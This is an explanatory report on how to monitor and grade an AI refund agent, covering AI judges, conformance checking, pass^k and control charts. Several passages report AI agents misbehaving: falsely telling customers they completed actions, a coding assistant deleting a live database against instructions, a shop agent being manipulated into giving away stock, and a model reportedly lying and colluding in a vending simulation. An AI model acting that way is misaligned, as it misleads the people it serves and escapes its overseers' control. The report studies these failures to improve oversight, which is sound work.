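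People also defer to AI when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Checking refunds against a policy also requires understanding rules. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, while people who were sceptical of AI did better. Expertise reduces this deference but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

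Blind double grading addresses both deference and disagreement. Two reviewers each decide what refund was due, without seeing the agent's decision or each other's answer. Someone then compares their answers with what the agent did, and a third reviewer settles disagreements. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it.

Blinding takes some preparation. The file has to end at the moment of decision, since a later angry email would reveal a refusal. *LLM-REVal* (2025) used blinding to compare research papers by people with papers by a language model. Two graders independently assessed each of 15 pairs without knowing which papers the model had written. The researchers removed figures, appendices and references that might have revealed this, which may have made some papers look less complete. The graders agreed moderately (kappa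 of about 0.52).

Double grading 400 cases takes 67 hours instead of 33. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of wrong decisions, both miss only 9%. But reviewers trained on the same policy tend to misread it in the same places, so the gain is smaller. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether double reading reduces misses of rare targets.

### How an AI judge works

To build an AI judge, the retailer writes an instruction with the current policy, a definition of each kind of error and a few graded examples. For each case, it also gives the judge the refund file as it stood when the agent decided. The judge returns a verdict of right or wrong, and usually a reason. The retailer then has the judge grade cases that people have already graded blind. The retailer should use some of these cases to refine the instruction and others to measure accuracy, because the judge will look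 more accurate on the cases used for refinement than on new ones.

A judge's apparent performance depends heavily on how it is measured. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026, using about 541,000 judgments. On a widely used set of chatbot answers, 85% agreement with human experts corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Results on one test were also a poor guide to results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on that set and 20th on a harder one with objectively correct answers. A retailer therefore has to test a judge on the retailer's own refunds, even if the model has a good reputation.

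A judge that compares two answers, for instance from the old and new versions of an agent, can have position bias, favoring an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, so the worst judge chose the same position about 69% of the time. Two of the judges had a strong position bias even though they gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, so an evaluator can find this bias by swapping the order of the answers but not by repeating the question.

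The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, with correlations below 0.011. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that also read images, found that wordiness biased them more than position did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured longer answers, but one preferred concise ones. The studies used different tests. Padding an answer without changing its meaning isolates the bias better than correlating length with verdicts across ordinary answers. For refunds, the retailer could pad the agent's explanations and see whether the verdicts change.

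Other biases concern who wrote the answer or how its author reached it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. *MM-JudgeBias* found it in judges that read images, but in *Judging the Judges* the judges' preferences varied and did not always favour their own model family. Choosing a judge from a different supplier than the agent's is an easy precaution, but it is not guaranteed to help. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another bias, overlooking faulty reasoning when the final result is right. This matters most for agents that take many steps, since they can reach a correct decision by an improper route.

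### When the judge itself changes

Suppliers regularly replace their models, and a new version can grade the same decisions differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model seemed stricter, but on ordinary proposals the difference could have been due to chance. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reports might not have noticed the problem.

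A new judge, like a stricter human reviewer, can raise the measured error rate even when the agent stays the same, so error rates from before and after the switch aren't comparable. Li separates changes in the judge from changes in the agent with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-graded cases that the current judge keeps regrading. The cases and human grades stay the same, so only a change in the judge can systematically shift the results. In Li's tests, this method identified a switch to a new version of Google's Gemini as a change of judge in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the effects of a stricter grading instruction in 110 of 120 runs.

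Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 gradings before a new judge takes over. If the scores have shifted but the order of cases is the same, the organisation can recalibrate. If the order has changed, it must regrade the old cases, and if the judge no longer distinguishes good cases from bad ones, the organisation should not use that judge. At Li's price for a strong model, 200 gradings cost about 31 cents, though the human grades needed for the audit cost much more. The anchor set should include plenty of ordinary cases, because Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the specially selected anchors as on the ordinary proposals.

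### Correcting the judge's count

Even a stable judge gives a biased error rate. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right decisions that it passes. The flagged rate therefore combines real errors with false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

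Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Its formulas estimate the share of correct answers instead of errors, so sensitivity and specificity are reversed from their use here. In its simulations, confidence intervals calculated from the raw count almost never contained the true rate, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

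Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 refund decisions (5%), with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated error rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or 2.6%, which is under the 3% limit. About 208 of the flagged decisions are wrong and 292 are false alarms. If the specificity is 0.98 instead, the estimate is 0.03/0.78, or 3.8%, which is over the limit. The estimate rises because a judge with higher specificity raises fewer false alarms, so more of the 500 flagged decisions must be wrong.

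The verdict thus depends on a difference of one percentage point in specificity, which is hard to measure. Reviewers would have to grade about 4,500 right decisions to estimate specificity to within half a point either way at 95% confidence. Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 400 decisions contains only about ten wrong ones on which to test whether the judge notices errors.

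### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sources without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The method, described in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Science*, 2023), takes the average machine grade over a large set of cases and subtracts the average amount by which machine grades exceed human grades on a small random sample. The result is valid no matter how inaccurate the machine is, as long as the human grades are right and the sample represents the same population. Survey statisticians have long used a similar estimator.

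Later versions add a weight λ, which sets how much the machine grades count:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people grade 400 random decisions and find 12 wrong, or 3.0%. The judge flags 24 of the same 400, or 6.0%, but 5.0% of the other 9,600. The sample probably contains more errors than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 3.0%. With λ = 1, the original method, it is 3.0% + (5.0% − 6.0%) = 2.0%. With λ = 0.4, it is 3.0% + 0.4 × (5.0% − 6.0%) = 2.6%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human grades alone.

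The table shows how much a judge helps, calculated from the published formulas. It assumes 400 human grades of randomly chosen outputs, 10,000 machine grades, a true error rate of 2.6%, and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0.80 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.95 |
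| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.4) | 0.66 |

With this judge, two of the three ways of using 10,000 machine grades give a less precise estimate than ignoring them. The best one makes 400 human reviews as precise as about 570, saving about 14 hours. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995 would lower the standard error to 0.43, equivalent to almost 1,400 reviews. The weaker judge adds little precision because errors are rare and its false alarms outnumber them. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven real judges on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None made the corrected estimate more precise than human grading alone, though one did on an easier set of questions. Machine grading of every case is still useful for finding individual errors to correct.

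An organisation might save money by grading a sample once and reusing it for months. Lee and colleagues show that if only the true error rate changes in that time, the correction by sensitivity and specificity stays unbiased, but prediction-powered inference does not. If the retailer measured the gap between judge and humans when 2% of decisions were wrong, and the true rate then rose to 3.5%, prediction-powered inference would report about 3.2%.

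However, the correction works only if the judge is as accurate on the new cases as on the old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. A judge's quality can be measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one calibration for two models can even lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse. The retailer therefore could not assume that its autumn calibration still held after Christmas, when electronics made up half of all requests. It needs a fresh random sample each month, and a separate one for each version of the agent it wants to compare. Fiedler recommends checking and reporting the judge's quality for each system,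 with confidence intervals, before trusting any corrected figure.

All these methods assume the human grades are correct. If reviewers miss three in ten wrong decisions and make no other mistakes, a true error rate of 3.5% will be measured as about 2.5%, and adding machine grades will only make the retailer more confident in the wrong figure. Spending on blind grading, planted errors and a clearer policy may therefore improve the estimate more than spending on a better judge.

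## How is the work of an agent that takes many steps checked?

A reviewer who grades a refund decision against the policy doesn't see the steps the agent took to reach it. To settle one request, the agent may look up the order, read the policy, ask an employee for approval, pay the money and email the customer. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, even when its final decision is right.

A trace is the record of one run. For each step, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records the tool the agent called, the arguments it passed (such as an order number and an amount), the result, and the step's place in the sequence. This is enough to reconstruct what the agent did, but not to judge what it told the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also keeps the messages, the policy and the state of the database, so a reviewer can check whether the agent followed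 the policy, described it correctly, reported the data accurately and did what it said it had done. The retailer should also store the version of the policy and of the agent's instructions with each trace, so that a reviewer months later can tell which rules applied during the run.

### End state, path and side effects

The end state is the condition of the retailer's records after the run. For a refund, the ledger should show one payment of the right amount to the right card. The check has to use the ledger because the agent's final message can be false.

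*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service tasks and compares the final database with the correct one. In 47% of the failed retail runs and 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent told the customer it had completed an action that it hadn't. That is about one in ten of all runs in those two domains. In telecom, this happened in only 3% of failed runs. The difference may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, but one domain isn't enough to confirm this.

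AI judges that read these transcripts were poor at noticing the false claims because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. The best judge had an area under the curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. A retailer can instead query its ledger to find out for certain whether a payment went out, but somebody still has to judge whether the customer was due one.

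The path is the sequence of steps the agent took, including which tools it used, in what order and with whose approval. Suppose an agent pays a customer the $340 they are owed without checking their identity. The end state is correct only because the person happened to be honest, and the same path would have paid an impostor. An agent can also make every required check and still refuse a valid claim because the order table has the wrong delivery date. Naveed and colleagues add that a final response can conceal loops, unnecessary tool calls and partly finished tasks.

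Cao and colleagues measured how often agents make errors in runs that end successfully. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and then disqualified successful runs in which the agent had, for example, broken the policy, misstated it or invented data. They disqualified between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and domain. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3.

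These figures probably overstate the danger, because any violation disqualifies a run, whether it is a wrong sentence about the policy or a forbidden payment. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 disqualified airline runs and agreed with GPT-5 on about 94% of them, but this check can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed.

Reading those traces also revealed a pattern that a success rate could not show. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action, got the customer's confirmation and then never made the tool call. This pattern suggests a repair, such as a rule that keeps a case open until the promised payment appears in the ledger. A reviewer of refund traces would do well to check the ledger before reading the agent's closing message, find the first step that went wrong, and count how often each kind of fault occurs.

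Side effects are changes that the task didn't call for. A refund agent might cancel the rest of an order, overwrite an address or open a second case. The retailer can find many of these by comparing its databases before and after the run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a severe example, in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. But a strict comparison produces false alarms. Cao and colleagues found that some of τ-bench's checks penalised any change to the database, even when the agent had found a legitimate solution that the designers hadn't foreseen. The retailer could list the changes that a refund may cause (one payment, one email, one case note) and have people review anything else.

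### Comparing the log with the permitted process

Businesses were checking whether staff and software followed procedures long before they had AI agents. One method is conformance checking, which finds where an event log differs from a model of the permitted process. It comes from process mining, the study of business processes through their logs. According to *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026), a run conforms if the log contains every required operation and no forbidden one. Ordinary software traces can serve as the log, so many organisations already have the data.

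Suppose the retailer requires an employee's approval for refunds above $200. The permitted process for such a refund has six steps: look up the order, read the policy, get approval, pay, email the customer and close the case. The log for a broken vacuum cleaner has five events:

| Event | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order | Vacuum cleaner, $340, delivered six days ago |
| 2 | Read returns policy | Damage claims valid for 30 days; approval needed above $200 |
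| 3 | Pay $340 to original card | Paid |
| 4 | Email customer | Sent |
| 5 | Close case | Closed |

The customer was due the money and got it, but nobody approved the payment.

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) names three main groups of methods, based on rules, token replay and alignments. Token replay moves markers through a diagram of the process and counts where they get stuck. In a rule-based check, the retailer writes down what must hold and gives each rule a weight. Elkoussy and Perez score a run as

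score = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules).

The retailer might have five rules: the agent looks up the order before paying, reads the policy before paying, gets approval before paying more than $200, pays exactly once, and emails the customer afterwards. The run breaks only the approval rule. If all the rules have equal weight, it scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If approval has a weight of 4 and the other rules 1 each, it scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.50.

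An alignment matches the log to the permitted sequence that fits it best and counts the unmatched steps. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes this as the state of the art. In this example, only the approval is unmatched. The usual score is 1 minus the number of unmatched steps divided by the number there would be if nothing matched. With 5 logged steps and 6 permitted ones, the run scores 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. The alignment also shows that the approval is missing between events 2 and 3.

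The same run can therefore score 0.91, 0.80 or 0.50, and averaging across runs makes a skipped approval harder to see. If 50 of the month's 10,000 runs skip the approval and the rest are perfect, the average alignment score is 0.9995. Scores are useful for tracking many small deviations over time, but for a rule that must never be broken, the retailer should count the runs that break it.

A process model can also be too strict. An agent may reasonably read the policy before it looks up the order, but a model that allows only one sequence would count that as a fault. *MANTRA* (2026) addresses this by specifying which tool calls a run must contain, which it must not contain, and which must come before others. The check also depends on an accurate log. If an employee approved the refund by phone and the approval is missing from the log, the check will report a violation that never happened.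 If the agent can write the approval entry itself, the log may show an approval that nobody gave, so the entry should come from the system in which employees approve payments.

The overall order of an agent's calls deserves particular attention, because it was the weakest point for all seven models that Elkoussy and Perez tested on 12 kinds of procedure. The tasks used artificial tools that did simple arithmetic, so the result may not apply to refunds. People can also use the same rules to check a payment before it goes through, but they have to wait until the run ends to know whether the agent emailed the customer afterwards.

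### Whether the agent would succeed again

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in about 90% of runs (0.98⁵). To stay within the retailer's limit of 3% wrong decisions, it would have to get each step right about 99.4% of the time. In practice the steps are rarely independent. An agent that opens the wrong order will get the later steps wrong too, unless it notices the mistake and corrects it.

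Repeating the whole run has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs succeeds in all of eight repeats only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k, with τ-bench in 2024. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For a task with n runs and c successes, the estimate is

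pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6. The similar-looking pass@k is much more lenient, since it requires only one success in k attempts.

The 43% assumes that every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is also 90%. The results of Cao and colleagues for retail tasks lie between these extremes:

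| Model | Average success | All four runs succeed | Some succeed | None succeed | All four succeed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 34% | 8% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 46% | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 31% | 52% | 17% | 4% |

If GPT-5 had had a 79% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on only 39% of them. The retailer can identify the tasks on which an agent always fails and send them to employees. Tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds are harder to manage, because two customers with the same claim may get different answers, and the retailer can't identify these tasks by testing each one only once.

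Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 more recent models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two sets. The first set had 165 GAIA tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The second had 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04.

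Consistency remained low across all the models. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of releases and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which matters wherever an approval has to come first. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

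Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and the researchers used only one agent design for each set. Inconsistency also shrinks as success rates approach 100%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 92%. More capable models may therefore solve much of this problem, and the retailer can test this on its own cases. It could run each of 50 past requests eight times in a copy of its systems where no real money moves, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

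### How the builders of agents check them

Few organisations seem to work this systematically. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Eighty-six of the survey responses concerned agents in production or pilots. Among the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on different users.

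The builders made this manageable by limiting how long agents ran without human intervention. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person can read a trace of that length, and several of the interviewed teams had employees approve each action before it took effect. The teams that used AI judges combined them with human review, and some sent low-confidence cases to experts and sampled the rest at random. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed rates.

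Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes how DBS Bank prepares credit memos with chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents. People at the bank remain responsible for the final analysis. This matters because if each of 70 agents in a row were right 98% of the time and none corrected another's mistakes, only about 24% of memos would be free of errors. The ride-hailing company Lyft checks its agents by combining records of their live behaviour with offline tests and automated grading. Lorica cautions that most published results on such deployments come from vendors or the companies using the agents.

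### Project Vend

Some faults don't show in any single trace. A clear public example comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the shop as an experiment for about a month in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. They let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025).

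Many of the agent's conversations would look like good customer service to a reviewer. It found suppliers for unusual requests, answered politely and gave people discounts when they asked. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced it would end discount codes. Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. The shop's net value fell over the month, and the steepest drop came from metal cubes that the agent sold for less than it had paid for them.

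The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers newer models with better tools. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic believes one of the most effective changes was forcing the agent to follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer. The company also added a second agent as manager, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing the revenue entirely. A monitor that tracked only discounts would have missed the rise in refunds and credits. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

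The accounts could show that the shop was doing better but not why, because Anthropic had changed the models, tools and instructions, and customers had begun to tire of haggling. Steady profits did not mean that the agent could withstand people who set out to exploit it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine, manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

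Andon Labs went on to larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that people could hardly run the vending machine much better than the AI did, but conceded that shops and cafés were messier, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In April 2026 the company opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of the money went on setting up, but the agent had also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. A reviewer who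 saw only the latest napkin order, and not the earlier ones, could find nothing wrong with it.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still not profitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of the same company's San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. To find that kind of fault, somebody has to compare the agent's decisions over several weeks with the rules it was supposed to apply.

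An agent can reach a profitable end state by an unacceptable path. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182. According to LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026), TechCrunch reported in July that Opus 5 had lied and colluded to get its result. A single run produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so few people would find this behavior by reading from the beginning. The instructions make the year-end bank balance the only measure of success, which may be partly to blame.

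## How can a real deterioration be told from chance?

The number of errors people find varies from month to month even if nothing has changed, whether they grade single decisions or whole traces. With 400 random reviews a month and a true error rate of 2%, the retailer's reviewers find 8 errors on average. If they find 7 in February and 12 in March, the agent may be as good as before.

Comparing each monthly sample with the 3% acceptance limit can still produce false alarms. The limit equals 12 errors in 400, and a sample exceeds that about 6% of the time when the true rate is still 2%. A retailer that treated every such month as a breach would have a better than even chance of at least one false alarm a year.

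### Control charts

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to separate the ordinary variation of a manufacturing process from variation with a specific cause. The chart plots a measure over time, with a centre line at its usual level and a control limit on either side. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits for a proportion, three standard errors from the centre:

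p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the refund agent, p is 2% and n is 400, so the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the upper limit is 4.1%, or 16.4 errors. The retailer therefore investigates when reviewers find 17 or more. The chart has no lower limit because it would be below zero. A month with no errors would still be suspicious, because it should happen only about once in 3,200 months. The more likely explanation is that the reviewers have stopped checking properly.

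If the true rate stays at 2%, reviewers will find 17 or more errors in only about 0.3% of months, or roughly one false alarm every 25 years. Setting the limit high enough to keep false alarms this rare also slows detection. If the true rate doubles to 4%, reviewers have about a 43% chance of finding 17 or more errors in any one month, so the alarm comes after 2.3 months on average. By then the agent has made about 460 more wrong decisions than it would have at the old rate. Grading 1,600 decisions a month would raise the chance of catching the change in the first month to about 98%, but would cost $4,000 a month instead of $1,000.

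These figures assume that the retailer knows its usual error rate. Suppose it measured the rate on a single month's sample and happened to find six errors. It would then set the centre line at 1.5% and investigate at 14 errors. If the true rate were 2%, it would get a false alarm about every 31 months, roughly ten times as often as if it had used the true rate. A better estimate would pool several months, leaving out any with a known fault.

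The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the underlying error rate is steady. Errors can share a cause, as when one corrupted price table leads to thirty wrong refunds in an afternoon. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each interaction with a language model may depend on earlier ones, and that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or users adapt. If past months varied more than the formula predicts, the retailer should widen the limits to reflect that variation.

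Charting clothing and electronics separately helps the retailer account for seasonal changes. Both charts stay level after Christmas, so the overall rise to 3.5% comes from a change in the mix of products.

### Cumulative sums

A control chart of this kind uses only one month's errors at a time. Six months with 12 or 13 errors each would be strong evidence of a change, but the chart would not flag them because none comes near 17. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from month to month.

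The retailer first picks the size of change it most wants to catch, say from 2% to 3%, which is from 8 errors a month to 12. It sets a reference value halfway between, at 10. Each month it adds the number of errors above 10 to a running sum, or subtracts the number below 10, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + errors − 10).

Here it raises the alarm when the sum reaches 10.

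| Month | Errors found | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | +3 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | +2 | 11: alarm |

At the usual rate, the sum loses two errors a month on average and keeps returning to zero. At 3%, it gains two a month, so a small but lasting change will eventually trigger the alarm. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the halfway reference value is best for the targeted change. No other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects that change sooner.

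The next table compares the average time each of the two charts takes to raise an alarm, with 400 reviews a month. The figures are calculated from the binomial distribution and, for some cumulative-sum entries, a standard approximation.

| True error rate | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (a false alarm) | 25 years | 30 years |
| 3% | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| 3.5% | 4 months | 3 months |
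| 4% | 2.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 6% | 1.1 months | 1.2 months |

The cumulative sum halves the delay in detecting the change it was designed for and gives slightly fewer false alarms, but it has no advantage for a sudden large fault. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends Shewhart's charts for large shifts because they detect them quickly. The retailer can run both charts on the same reviews, though this will cause a few more false alarms.

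### The cost of looking often

Many teams use neither chart and instead run an ordinary significance test each month. They compare the latest sample with the usual rate and raise an alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies to each test, so over a year of monthly tests on fresh samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. Watching more measures also makes a false alarm more likely. A three-sigma chart has about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a year, but if the retailer kept ten independent ones, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 33%.

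Dashboards that update with every case make false alarms more likely. Li checked an AI judge for changes using fixed cases that humans had graded. He followed what he describes as standard industry practice, running a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after each new observation. In 60 simulated runs on each of two datasets, the test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing changed. When the judge did change, some of the apparent detections came before the change.

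The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the tests. With twelve monthly tests at 0.42% each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But the retailer has to know in advance how many tests it will run. For monitoring with no end date, it could give each test a smaller share than the one before. One such scheme leaves only 0.02% for the twelfth test, so a fault that starts in December has to be much more obvious to be detected than one that starts in January.

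### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Another kind of test allows the retailer to check the result after every review and stop whenever it likes. The test uses a score that starts at 1. Each wrong decision doubles the score, and each right one multiplies it by 0.969. The retailer raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is at most 3%, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

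The reason is that the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each review that the decision will be wrong. At an error rate of exactly 3%, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969, which is just under 1. The gambler can't expect to gain, and at lower error rates can expect to lose. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, a plan to stop there would be worth more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible with these bets. This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which such a score has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value.

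The multipliers come from comparing two error rates. A wrong decision is twice as likely at 6% as at 3%, and a right one is 0.94/0.97 = 0.969 times as likely. If the true rate really is 6%, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.06 × ln 2 + 0.94 × ln 0.969 = 0.012

per review. Reaching 20 takes a rise of ln 20 = 3.0, so the alarm comes after about 250 reviews, or less than three weeks at 400 a month.

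Scores of this kind are called e-processes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that, unlike classical tests, they control false alarms under any rule for when to sample and when to stop. The retailer can therefore order extra reviews after a bad day, as long as it still draws the cases at random.

This score is poor at detecting a small breach. At an error rate of 3.5%, wrong decisions are too rare to make up for the losses on the right ones, so the score tends to shrink. It tends to grow only when the error rate is above about 4.3%. The retailer could make smaller bets, multiplying the score by 1.167 for a wrong decision and 0.995 for a right one. The score would then grow at 3.5%, but it would need about 7,300 reviews, or 18 months of work, to reach 20. An ordinary test, done once, would need about 7,600 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting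 the same difference. Both methods need this many reviews because 3.5% and 3% differ by only two errors in 400 reviews.

In the Christmas problem, the retailer can therefore learn within three or four months that its error rate has risen above the usual 2%, but may need a year and a half to show that the rate is above the 3% it has promised to stay under. That is far too long to wait before looking for a cause.

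### Testing for harm in models

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) turns this idea into a general monitor. Before launch, an organisation uses a sample with true labels to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. In live use, it keeps updating a lower bound on the current error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is below a chosen level, however the data change.

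The researchers tested the monitor on a network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits, feeding it distorted images 50 at a time. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm was shifting the digits to a different position in the image, which is arguably the one that troubles a human reader least. In another test, a network had to give a set of labels containing the right one at least 90% of the time. The researchers added fog to the photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest consistently did enough damage to matter. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have stopped the system for the thinner fog too.

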